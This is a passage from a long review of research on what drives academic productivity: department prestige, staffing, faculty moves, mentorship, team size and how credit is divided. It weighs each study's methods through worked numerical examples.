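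They first paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments of different prestige. They then paired people who had similarly prestigious doctorates and similar numbers of papers and citations before hiring, but whose employers differed in prestige. Both comparisons also matched on age, gender, postdoctoral training and how much people in the subfield usually publish. The results cover the first five years after hiring.

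| | More prestigious doctorate, similar employer | More prestigious employer, similar doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra papers | None detectable | 5.1 |
| Published more than their match | 52.1% of pairs | 57.4% of pairs |
| Average extra citations | 301 | 344 |

Researchers employed by more prestigious departments published more papers on average, but those with doctorates from more prestigious institutions did not. In 42.6% of pairs, the person at the less prestigious department published at least as much as the person at the more prestigious one.

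The result for doctorates is consistent with elite training raising output, because everyone in the study had already won a faculty job. Suppose elite training adds two papers to anyone's output over five years, and a department hires only people it expects to write about 20. Its elite graduates and its other hires will all write about 20, because the others make up the two papers through greater ability or effort. Comparing colleagues therefore can't detect the effect of the training. Still, for a committee choosing among finalists with similar records, the name of the doctoral university adds little to a forecast of how much each will publish.

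Way and colleagues also checked whether elite departments are more productive only because they choose or keep more productive people. Among 555 recent hires, those who joined a department ranked ten places higher had published only 0.28 more papers each, on average, in the five years before hiring. Elite departments did not lose more of their new professors than other departments. If high expectations drove productivity, newcomers' output should have moved towards their new department's norm, but for most it did not. By elimination, Way and colleagues attribute the difference to the working environment.

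Selection may still explain part of the gap. The middle of the top fifth of the 205 departments is about 164 places above the middle of the bottom fifth. At 0.28 papers for every ten places, that comes to a gap of 4.6 papers before hiring, so roughly a quarter of the 17-paper gap after hiring may have existed already. Hiring committees also see letters and interviews, which Way and colleagues acknowledge could reveal promise that a publication record does not.

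### Students and postdocs at elite universities

A rich department can offer its professors more non-faculty researchers to work with. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) combined publication records for 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines with a federal survey of graduate students and postdocs. It divided each professor's papers into group papers, written with non-faculty researchers at the same address, and individual papers, which were the rest.

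In 12 disciplines, including biology and computer science, professors usually publish with the junior researchers they supervise. Professors in these disciplines averaged 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the other 13 disciplines. They published no more individual papers (0.74 a year, compared with 0.78), so the whole difference came from group papers.

Prestigious departments have far more junior researchers to write those papers. In the 12 disciplines, the top tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the bottom tenth. The ratio was 1.4 in psychology and 8.2 in biology. Junior researchers published at almost the same rate across institutions.

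This helps explain a puzzling result in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019). Graduates of Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford held around half of the faculty posts at the top 25 computer science departments, yet authors at those four universities were about as prolific as authors in the rest of the field. Blackburn and colleagues counted all authors, including students. A professor with many students can have an unusually long publication list even if the average author in the department does not.

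Staff numbers don't account for the whole advantage. With each step up a ten-level scale of prestige, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with members of their research group and 0.04 more without them. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain the increase in papers written without group members, which is about 40% of the total increase.

To test whether staff numbers affect group size, Zhang and colleagues studied professors who changed universities in mid-career. Some had moved to departments with more funded researchers per professor, and others to departments with fewer. Zhang and colleagues compared professors from the two groups who were in the same discipline and had similar propensity scores. The propensity score is a professor's estimated chance of moving to a better-staffed department, given their rank, gender, past output and group size before the move, and the prestige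 and staffing of their old department.

Among the 778 professors in this comparison, those who went to better-staffed departments had 0.9 more group members three to four years later. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with 0.1 to 1.7 extra members.

The outcome was group size, which Zhang and colleagues connect to papers through the strong relationship between how many group members professors have had and how many group papers they have written. Part of that relationship is automatic, because the study counted someone as a group member only if they had coauthored a paper with the professor. Output also need not rise in proportion to group size. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied 398 group leaders in the UK life sciences and found that groups twice as large produced less than twice as many papers.

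### Professors who change universities

In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) studied 11,535 professors who changed universities in the United States between 2011 and 2020. They found little sign that professors published more after moving to a better department, which is evidence against the idea that better departments make people more productive.

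The study fitted a straight line to each person's yearly output before the move, extended it past the move and measured how far actual output departed from it. The average departure was about 3% and the largest about 5%, with no sustained gain even among professors who moved up in prestige. Four years after the move, citation impact was about 11% below its earlier trend. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of coauthors who were new.

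The adjustment for earlier trends makes a large difference. Without it, movers' output after the move was 1.2 to 1.8 papers a year higher in a comparison with professors who stayed put. Yan and Ni attribute the rise to momentum, since many people move while their output is already growing.

Projecting a straight line from a professor's output before a move can also hide a real benefit of moving. Suppose a professor publishes two, three and four papers in the three years before a move, so the line predicts five, six and seven in the next three. Suppose also that output would have levelled off at four a year without the move, and that the new job raises it to five. The move has added one paper a year, but the method shows an average shortfall of one paper a year. This problem is probably worst for young professors, whose output often grows quickly for a few years and then slows.

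Yan and Ni also ran a test that does not depend on the line. They matched 6,837 movers with colleagues who stayed in the same department, held the same rank and had similar output. Movers' output changed by 0.6% less than their colleagues' did, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that moving in itself has little effect on productivity. It is weaker evidence about moving somewhere better, because the test combines moves in every direction, so gains from moving up could cancel losses from moving down.

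What counts as a move "up" also depends on how prestige is measured. Yan and Ni based prestige on the moves themselves, so a university that attracted many professors tended to rank higher. In their data, 35.2% of moves went up and 20.0% went down. When they shuffled the moves at random, keeping the number of arrivals and departures at each university the same, 36.3% went up and 25.3% went down, so most of the imbalance is built into the measure. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, found that professors were equally likely to move up and down.

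### Why the studies disagree

The three studies compared different people and measured different things.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way and colleagues | New professors at more and less prestigious departments | Papers in first five years | 5.1 more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Professors who moved to better- and worse-staffed departments | Group members after three to four years | 0.9 more |
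| Yan and Ni | Movers and their own earlier trends | Papers per year | Within about 5% of trend |

Career stage is one likely reason for the disagreement. A new professor has no group and depends on the employer for students, equipment and time, while an established professor can bring grants, collaborators and unfinished projects to a new university. Yan and Ni found no lasting gain among assistant professors who moved either, which counts against this explanation, but those people had already started a group elsewhere. Their rapid growth before the move also makes the straight-line forecast least reliable for them.

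Staffing could explain more. Yan and Ni sorted moves by prestige and did not record whether each person gained students or postdocs. Suppose each extra group member adds half a paper a year. The 0.9 extra members in Zhang and colleagues' comparison would then add 0.45 papers a year, or 9% for a professor who publishes five. This is the difference between people who moved to better-staffed departments and people who moved to worse-staffed ones. If half of it is a gain for the first group and half a loss for the second, each group's output would differ from its earlier trend by less than 5%. An average over both groups would show almost no change.

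In engineering, medicine and the applied sciences, where extra staff may help most, Yan and Ni did find modest gains some years after a move. But they tested nine fields over several years, so one or two of these gains could be due to chance.

The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A first job at a well-staffed department probably raises output, while a typical move later in a career changes it little. The size of the first effect is uncertain because no one assigns new professors to departments at random.

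Part of the gain also comes from students' work, because these paper counts give professors full credit for work they share with their students. An employer comparing two professors should ask how many people worked for each. Twelve papers from a group of three may be a better sign than 20 from a group of ten, particularly if the new job comes with no staff.

### Prestige and citations

Prestige is more closely tied to citations than to paper counts. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, studied researchers in six scientific fields who had been publishing for at least 15 years. After 15 years, those at elite institutions had written 8.5% more papers than the others and had 62.1% more citations. Differences in whom they had worked with explained a large part of both advantages.

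*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found a similar pattern. Professors in the United States who trained abroad published 1.13 more papers a year than US-trained professors, and wrote more of the papers in the top 1% by citations. Among professors at the same university, in the same broad field, rank and year, those who trained abroad still published 0.89 more papers a year, but the gap in top papers disappeared. Their advantage in highly cited papers was therefore associated with where they worked, but most of their extra output was not.

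A famous employer could raise citations by making work more visible. Wapman and colleagues cite evidence that papers from prestigious institutions are more likely to be accepted when reviewers can see the authors' names. Researchers at elite universities could also be cited more because those universities recruit people whose work is already well cited. Yan and Ni's results favour the recruitment explanation, since moving to a more prestigious university did not generally raise citation impact, except among full professors. Way and colleagues found that a prestigious doctorate brought extra citations but not extra papers, which suggests that some of the benefit of a famous name, or of the contacts that come with it, lasts after a person leaves.

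### How much graduates of one department differ

All the comparisons of professors leave out graduates who never got a faculty job. *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (Conley and Önder, 2014) includes them. Its sample was about 14,300 people who earned doctorates at 154 American and Canadian institutions, according to *The productivity of PhDs* (2014), which quotes *The Economist*. The study counted an article in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, as one paper and converted other articles to the same scale.

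Six years after graduating, the median graduate of the top ten departments had published less than 0.03 of such a paper, although some graduates had presumably taken jobs that did not require publications. In every department, the best graduates published far more than the rest, and a department's rank was a poor predictor of how much its graduates published. In these data, graduates of Carnegie Mellon, Rochester and San Diego published about as well as those of Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

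By contrast, Baghestanian and Popov (2014), in *Alma Mat(t)er(s)*, found that the rank of an economist's doctoral institution was the most important predictor of early success, followed by the first job. However, they concentrated on top researchers, and a department's rank could help distinguish among the most successful economists even if it predicts little about the typical graduate.

Graduates of the same department differ widely in productivity, which limits how much a selector can learn from the department's name. Conley and Önder conclude, in a passage quoted in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, that only the top 10% to 20% of a typical class are likely to build a record that could earn tenure at a medium-level research university. If the share were 20% at one department and 10% at a lower-ranked one, a graduate picked at random from either would probably not build such a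 record.

| Who builds a strong record | Chance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 72% |
| Only the graduate of the higher-ranked department | 18% |
| Only the graduate of the lower-ranked department | 8% |
| Both | 2% |

Always choosing the graduate of the higher-ranked department doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%. But half of the top fifth of researchers in the lower-ranked department's class will build a strong record, so a candidate known to be in that fifth has a 50% chance, compared with 20% for a random graduate of the higher-ranked department. No one can identify the top fifth perfectly in advance, but a selector who reads the candidates' work needs to be only moderately accurate to do better than one who goes by the department's name.

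## Mentors and their students' later careers

A doctoral student usually spends years working under one or two mentors, and successful mentors tend to have successful students. There are three common explanations. The selection explanation is that the best students seek out the best mentors, who can choose among many applicants. The teaching explanation is that mentors pass on skills students would not have learned elsewhere. The reputation explanation is that a mentor's name and contacts bring students jobs, citations and prize nominations regardless of what the students have learned.

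All three explanations can be true at once, but they have different practical consequences. If selection explains the whole effect, a famous mentor on a CV is a useful sign of ability, but assigning famous mentors to more students would not improve their careers.

### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tried to remove selection by studying mentors who had not yet become famous. The researchers used thesis records and two online family trees of academics to trace 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who would not. The two groups were alike on 11 traits, including papers, citations, number of students and university rank, from the start of their careers until the year of the prize.

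Two mentors with the same record should attract equally good students. Ma and colleagues argue that if the students of a mentor who later wins a prize still do better, that mentor probably had a skill the record did not yet show. They counted only students who graduated before the prize, and they got similar results for those who graduated at least ten years before it.

In the raw data, the future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely as the other students to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. Regressions on the matched groups, which also adjusted for other differences, reduced these ratios to 2.1 and 1.4. The paper's abstract gives a two- to fourfold difference, but the regressions support only the bottom of that range. They may slightly underestimate the benefit of a good mentor, because they adjust for the students' own citations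 and coauthors, which the mentor could have improved.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of students had been equally able. The shares of each group who got first jobs in each of three tiers of universities differed by at most half a percentage point. Early on, the future prizewinners' students had 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the others, and they overtook the others only about ten years after graduating. Ma and colleagues suggest that the prizewinners' students had learned things that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem or answer a reviewer, and that the benefits took time to show.

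Late success also fits the reputation explanation, since some of the mentors had won their prizes by then. Ma and colleagues left out citations to papers that student and mentor wrote together, but a famous mentor can nominate former students for prizes. In their regressions, having a mentor in the National Academy was associated with about twice the odds of joining it. This association was stronger than the one for having a future prizewinner as a mentor. Existing members elect new ones, so contacts may well help.

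Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a mentor may win a prize for work that unusually good students helped produce. Matching mentors on their records up to the prize would not rule this out.

### Students who choose their own topics

Students in Ma and colleagues' data did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors. This is easier to explain if good mentors teach skills that transfer to new problems than if students succeed by inheriting a fashionable research programme.

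The study by Ma and colleagues is weaker evidence that a student should leave the mentor's field, because it compared topics across whole careers. Someone who wins grants and runs a laboratory for 30 years has more chances to branch out than someone who stops after a few papers, so success may lead to new topics as well as result from them.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, found that students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics had the highest long-term impact when their topics diverged moderately from their mentors'. They grouped the papers of each mentor and student into topics according to which papers later authors cited together. Most students in the top fifth by citations worked on some of their mentor's topics and some new ones. Few students worked only on new topics, and these students were slightly rarer in the top fifth than in the whole sample.

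The method exaggerates the advantage of mixing topics. A topic counted only if it contained at least ten papers, so a student had to write ten papers on something the mentor had never studied for it to count as new. Students who published little would often appear to have followed their mentors even if they had tried something different. The top fifth, chosen by total citations, would have had more papers and so more topics that counted.

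### Early papers with a top scientist

Contacts may help even without a long apprenticeship. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, asked whether researchers benefit from writing a paper with a top scientist in their first three years of publishing. They defined a top scientist as someone among the 5% most cited in the discipline that year. From 22,601 researchers in four fields, they formed 4,875 pairs with similar early papers, early citations and institutional prestige, in which only one researcher had a top coauthor.

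The researcher with the top coauthor received 15% to 38% more citations in years 4 to 20, depending on the field, even excluding citations to the early papers. That researcher also later wrote with more top scientists they had not worked with before, as the reputation explanation predicts.

The benefit of having a top coauthor seemed largest for researchers with unremarkable early records. Among researchers outside the top tenth on early papers, citations and institutional prestige, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor had become top scientists by year 20, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Among those in the top tenth on all three measures, more than 75% became top scientists with or without a top coauthor.

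These percentages are far too high for a typical beginner. Li and colleagues included only people who published for at least 20 years, and 24.8% of them became top scientists. The matching also can't show why a top scientist agreed to work with one newcomer and not another. If the reason was a good idea or an impressive conversation, the newcomer might have done better even without the collaboration.

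Co-authorship is also an unreliable sign of mentorship. A senior coauthor may have supplied a dataset without ever meeting the junior one, and a mentor who gave months of advice may not be listed on the paper. In November 2020, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan published a paper in *Nature Communications* that treated senior coauthors as mentors and reported that junior women with more female mentors later had less impact. They retracted it the next month, after experts consulted by the journal agreed with critics that co-authorship was not a valid measure of mentorship.

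Studies that identify mentors from formal records avoid this mistake. One of them, *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships*, describes earlier findings on mentors' gender as mixed. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) linked about 8,000 economics graduates to their official advisers and found that the publishing gap between male and female graduates looked much the same whether the adviser was a man or a woman.

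### Learning from two different mentors

In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, most of them neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for a postdoc. They compared the wording of abstracts to measure how similar each trainee's research was to each mentor's, and how similar the two mentors' research was. A trainee counted as successful if they later trained at least one student or postdoc, which about 40% did.

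Trainees were more likely to succeed if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and their own work resembled that of both. Liénard and colleagues conclude that combining ideas from different fields helps. Their full statistical model only partly supports this. Dissimilarity between the mentors' work and similarity between the trainee's work and the postdoctoral mentor's still predicted who stayed in research, but similarity to the doctoral mentor's work added little.

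Having mentors with different expertise may also make a researcher's later success less predictable. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) analysed over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those whose supervisors differed in expertise were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none.

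In Liénard and colleagues' data, the postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one. For each extra person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of staying in research were 8.9% higher. This could mean that people learn the most important skills late in their training, but selection could also explain it. A professor hiring a postdoc can read the applicant's doctoral papers, while one admitting a doctoral student has much less evidence to judge by, so the best postdoctoral mentors may be better at picking people who will succeed.

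Liénard and colleagues tested two versions of the selection explanation. Trainees did not gain extra from moving to a mentor more prolific than their first, or from shifting towards the subject of a prolific mentor. These results make the two career strategies less likely as explanations, but the tests didn't measure how able the trainees were when the mentors chose them.

### Large groups and the people who leave them

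Successful mentors often have many students, who must share their time. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects students' careers in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. The details here come from an earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022). A student's group was everyone the same mentor had trained within five years of the student's graduation. Groups were large if they were in the top quarter by size for that year, and small if they were in the bottom quarter. Students "survived" if they trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduating.

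In the 1990s, students from large groups had an academic survival rate 30% to 40% lower than students from small ones. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that the published version of the study found a gap of 38% to 48% for the 1980s to 1995. Among survivors, however, those from large groups had more citations per year and trained more people. When the 2022 version counted everyone who had entered, students from small groups did better on both measures, except that chemists from large groups still trained more people.

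Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that 100 students enter each kind of group and that those who leave research receive no further citations.

| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Students who enter | 100 | 100 |
| Students who stay in research | 50 | 30 |
| Citations a year per person who stays | 30 | 40 |
| Citations a year per person who entered | 15 | 12 |

Among established researchers, former members of large groups have a third more citations than former members of small groups. The last row, where small groups are ahead, is more relevant to a student deciding which group to join.

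The large groups in this example need not have taught their students anything extra, because losing more of the weaker students could raise the average by itself. Suppose both kinds of group teach equally well and each admits 100 students: 30 who would go on to receive 40 citations a year, 20 who would receive 15, and 50 who would leave in any case. Small groups keep the first 50, who average 30 citations. Large groups also lose the 20 who would receive 15, so their remaining members average 40.

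Xing and colleagues suspect that busy mentors give each student too little attention. Students were less likely to stay in academia if their mentor published a lot, and in large groups, those who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who left. But mentors may also choose to write papers with the students who already look most likely to succeed.

Some of the gap in survival may come from the database, the Academic Family Tree, which relies on volunteers to add people. A large laboratory may list all its former members, while a small one may be listed only because a former student became successful and added it. That would make students from small groups look more likely to stay than they are. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing ten years after graduation, but that doesn't rule out this bias if the students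 from small groups who didn't stay were never in the database.

The result also seems to conflict with Liénard and colleagues' finding, from the same database, that people trained by prolific mentors were more likely to stay. This is possibly because Liénard and colleagues included only people who had reached a postdoctoral post. If large groups lose many students at the end of the doctorate, Liénard and colleagues would have missed those losses, while the other study would have counted them.

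### What happens when professors leave

The best evidence that mentors affect their students comes from cases in which professors left for reasons unrelated to the students. In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals as a natural experiment. By the end of 1934, about 18% of mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of 13, while many other departments lost none.

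Waldinger followed 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, all those for whom the study had data. Waldinger scored each professor by taking the total citations to their leading articles from 1925 to 1932 and dividing by eight, the number of years. A department's quality was the average score of the professors still there.

The study then compared changes in students' outcomes in departments that lost good professors with those elsewhere. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's students always having done better than average, and for changes that affected all German students in the same year. The table shows the estimated effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation.

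| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points higher |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points higher |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points higher |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 more |

Selection alone is unlikely to explain these very large effects, because the government did not choose whom to dismiss by how promising their students were. The results held when Waldinger excluded Jewish students, whom the regime also persecuted. Disruption is also unlikely to explain everything, because the estimates include ten departments whose average faculty quality rose when they lost professors who were less cited than their colleagues. The estimates also adjust for the number of students per professor, which rose where professors were dismissed.

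The study cannot separate the effect of professors' teaching from the effect of their reputation, because most of the dismissed professors emigrated and their students lost contacts and recommendations as well as instruction. It also measures the quality of a whole department rather than of each student's mentor. Mathematics students often changed university, so some of the strongest could in principle have left the damaged departments.

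The same events affected established researchers differently. Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect professors' own productivity, although the quality of their coauthors did. Students with no network outside their university depend much more on the people there.

*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) comes closer to isolating the effect of individual mentors. It examines a leading physics programme in Japan, where students whose adviser retired, moved or died usually stayed and continued under someone else. Replacing advisers should make students' progress more varied only if advisers differ in quality, because some students will then get a better adviser and others a worse one.

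Students' progress varied more after their adviser was replaced. Kikuchi and Nakajima estimate that having an adviser one standard deviation better adds about 0.64 first-author papers in top journals during a doctorate. The result held when they excluded papers students wrote with their adviser, and when they used only cases where an adviser moved or died, which students could not easily have foreseen. Changing advisers did not raise or lower progress on average, so disruption is not the main explanation.

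This is good evidence that the choice of mentor matters, at least in one programme, but it doesn't show that famous mentors are better. Kikuchi and Nakajima define a better adviser as one whose students make more progress, and such an adviser may have few prizes or citations.

Angrist and Diederichs' study of eight elite economics schools suggests that an adviser's fame can be a misleading guide to how much they help their students. Students of prolific advisers published more than other students at these schools. To see whether the advisers were responsible, Angrist and Diederichs looked at whole schools. Suppose a school's most prolific adviser always attracts its five best students. When that adviser leaves, the total output of the school's students will fall if the adviser had been improving the five students' work, but will not change if the five would have done equally well with anyone.

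At the level of whole schools, they found much weaker evidence that prolific advisers raised students' output, so much of the gap between students probably came from selection. The evidence of a real effect was strongest for the adviser's own research output. They found no sign that students did worse when their school enrolled more students, but a large programme can still consist of small groups.

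The German and American results need not conflict. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians and could not quickly replace them, while an elite economics school that loses one prolific adviser still has many others. Mentors may matter a great deal when the alternative is a much weaker department, and far less when it is another professor at the same school.

### What matching can and cannot rule out

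Ma and colleagues' result could be due to something nobody recorded, such as a student's originality or the resources of a mentor's department. It can't be due to future prizewinners having had more citations or fewer students, because the study compared them with mentors matched on both.

A rough calculation shows how much hidden selection would produce these results. Suppose exceptional students have a 5% chance of a major honour and others have a 1% chance, whoever their mentor is. If 10% of ordinary mentors' students are exceptional, 1.4% of those mentors' students will win one. About half of a future prizewinner's students would have to be exceptional for them to do 2.1 times as well through selection alone. A gap that large should probably have shown up in the students' first jobs. For the Academy ratio of 1.4, only about a quarter would have to be exceptional, and that difference would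 be much easier to miss.

Even a study that matched students perfectly could not separate the effect of a mentor's teaching from that of the mentor's reputation, because a student gets both from the same person. A selector should therefore treat a famous mentor on a CV as a modest point in the candidate's favour, and give more weight to what the mentor says about the candidate's own work. An organisation choosing mentors for newcomers would learn more from the records of each mentor's past students than from the mentor's fame, provided it includes the students who left.

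## Teams, solo work and individual credit

A new researcher's first papers are usually coauthored with a mentor, and often with several other people. Anyone judging that researcher has to work out which parts of the work were theirs.

### The growth of teams

In 1955, the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors, and by 2000 it had 3.5. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences and from 19% to 57% in mathematics, which needs no laboratories. The arts and humanities were the only area where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

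Team papers also attract more citations. In science and engineering, they averaged 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, solo authors were more likely than teams to write the most highly cited papers. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to get at least 1,000 citations. Leaving out self-citations reduces the advantage by only 5% to 10%, even though teams have more people who might cite their own work.

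In the 1990s, science and engineering papers with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author if the two split the citations equally. Someone who always works in pairs would therefore have to finish about 15% more papers than a solo researcher to earn as many citations after the split, which should be easy if each partner does half the work. But teams may form around projects that were already more promising or better funded, so these averages don't show that a solo researcher would gain by taking on a coauthor.

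### Dividing each paper among its authors

Most of the studies above give every author full credit for a paper. The alternative is fractional credit, in which each of n authors gets 1/n of the credit for the paper and its citations. *Fair ranking of researchers and research teams* illustrates the difference with three imaginary researchers who have identical records under full credit but different numbers of coauthors.

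| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Papers, full credit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Citations, full credit | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| h-index, full credit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Papers, fractional credit | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Citations, fractional credit | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| h-index, fractional credit | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |

Fractional credit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Okafor has 12 papers with six authors each, and Lindqvist has five papers with two authors each. Okafor is far ahead on full credit, but on fractional credit Lindqvist leads by 2.5 papers to 2.

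In computer science, whether people seem to be publishing more than they used to depends on which method is used. Blackburn and colleagues found that between 1990 and 2012 the most prolific authors appeared on a growing number of papers, but output per author fell when credit for each paper was divided among its coauthors. In 2012, the top 1% of authors published five or more papers on full credit but only 1.8 on fractional credit. Full credit also makes it harder to interpret Kwiek and Szymula's finding that researchers with more coauthors were more likely to reach the top tenth by output, because some of them may have contributed less to each paper.

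Equal shares are often wrong too. A student who did 70% of the work on a five-author paper and a colleague who lent an instrument each get 20% of the credit. *Fair ranking* also tries a version that accounts for authors' roles. In that version, B's total drops from 4 papers to 3.2 because B is never the corresponding author (the one who handles correspondence about the paper).

Each method also creates different incentives for adding co-authors. Under full credit, adding an author takes nothing away from the others. Under fractional credit, adding a fifth author cuts everyone's share from 25% to 20%, so the original four lose credit unless the fifth makes the paper at least 25% more valuable. Blackburn and colleagues oppose dividing credit. They found that papers at eight of ten leading computing conferences had more authors on average than other papers in the same subfield, and they suggest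 giving people extra credit for highly influential collaborations. That would suit a department that wants good collaborators, but it wouldn't help anyone tell who did the work.

### Do small teams produce more original work?

The disruption index, which Higashide and colleagues applied to hot streaks, is meant to distinguish papers that start a new line of research from papers that improve an existing one. The formula is

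D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D runs from −1, when all these later papers cite the paper together with at least one of its references, to 1, when they all cite it without any of them.

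Suppose 50 later papers cite an invented paper. Forty of them cite none of its references and ten cite at least one. Another 50 papers cite its references but ignore the paper itself. Then

D = (40 − 10) / (40 + 10 + 50) = 0.30

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, calculated the disruption score D for about 24 million journal articles, and for patents and software. A 1987 paper that introduced the model of self-organised criticality scored 0.86, because most later papers that cited it didn't also cite its references. A 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier, scored −0.58. One of its authors won a Nobel Prize for the work, so a negative score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

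Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. The most disruptive 5% of all papers included 8.6% of solo papers and 1.4% of papers with ten authors. But teams of ten were more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. They conclude that small teams tend to open up new directions and large teams tend to develop them.

They report most of their results as percentiles, which makes the differences look large. Review articles had an average D of −0.0009 (46th percentile), and the original papers they reviewed averaged 0.0008 (77th percentile). A gap of less than 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore spans nearly a third of the literature, and small errors in D can shift a paper's percentile just as much.

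Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and found that most of the decline in disruption with team size remained. This suggests that the decline is not mainly due to small teams attracting more original people. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), put the remaining share at nearly two thirds. If this is right, a researcher's disruption scores depend heavily on the size of the teams they have worked in, and someone from a large laboratory may look less original than they are.

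But the same person may take on different kinds of project alone and in a group, so the comparison doesn't prove that team size causes the difference. Small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large ones, which suggests that the choice of project matters. The pattern was also inconsistent in engineering and computer science, because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals.

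### Missing and long reference lists

The index depends on accurate reference lists. If a database lacked the invented paper's reference list, B and R would both be zero, all 50 citing papers would count towards F, and D would rise from 0.30 to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such errors explained Park, Leahey and Funk's earlier finding that science had become less disruptive over time. They looked up 100 papers that had the maximum score and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references.

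Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that Holst and colleagues had used a poor database, full of editorials, obituaries and *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, and it had the references for 45 of those 48. When Park and colleagues excluded every work without references from the data Holst and colleagues preferred, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. *Nature* published Holst and colleagues' critique in 2026 under a milder title, in which the errors "can partially drive" the decline.

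That dispute is about change over time, but missing references could also affect the comparison of team sizes if they are more common for works with few authors. They can't explain the whole team-size result, because *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) left out papers with fewer than five recorded references and still found that the standard index fell as teams grew.

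Huang and Xie blame the length of reference lists instead. Suppose the invented paper had cited one more source, a famous older paper. Five of the 40 papers in F also cite the famous paper, so they move to B, and 300 papers that weren't counted before join R. Now

D = (35 − 15) / (35 + 15 + 350) = 0.05

The extra reference cuts the score from 0.30 to 0.05, although the paper's findings are the same. In real data, average D falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30. About 85% of that fall remained when Huang and Xie randomly rewired who cited whom, which removes any real disruption.

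Large teams tend to cite more papers, but the averages differ less than one might expect from this argument. In the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 references, papers with four authors 34.7, and papers with ten or more 43.1. The problem comes mainly from solo papers with very short reference lists, which are unusually common and get the highest scores.

Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from team papers until every team size had the same spread of reference-list lengths as solo papers. Disruption now rose with team size. They describe this as a diagnostic exercise, and it is biased in favour of large teams. Suppose a solo paper with ten references and a team paper with 40 each build on one crucial earlier study. The solo paper keeps all its references, but randomly cutting the team paper's list to ten removes the crucial study three times out of four, which makes the team paper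 look more disruptive than it was.

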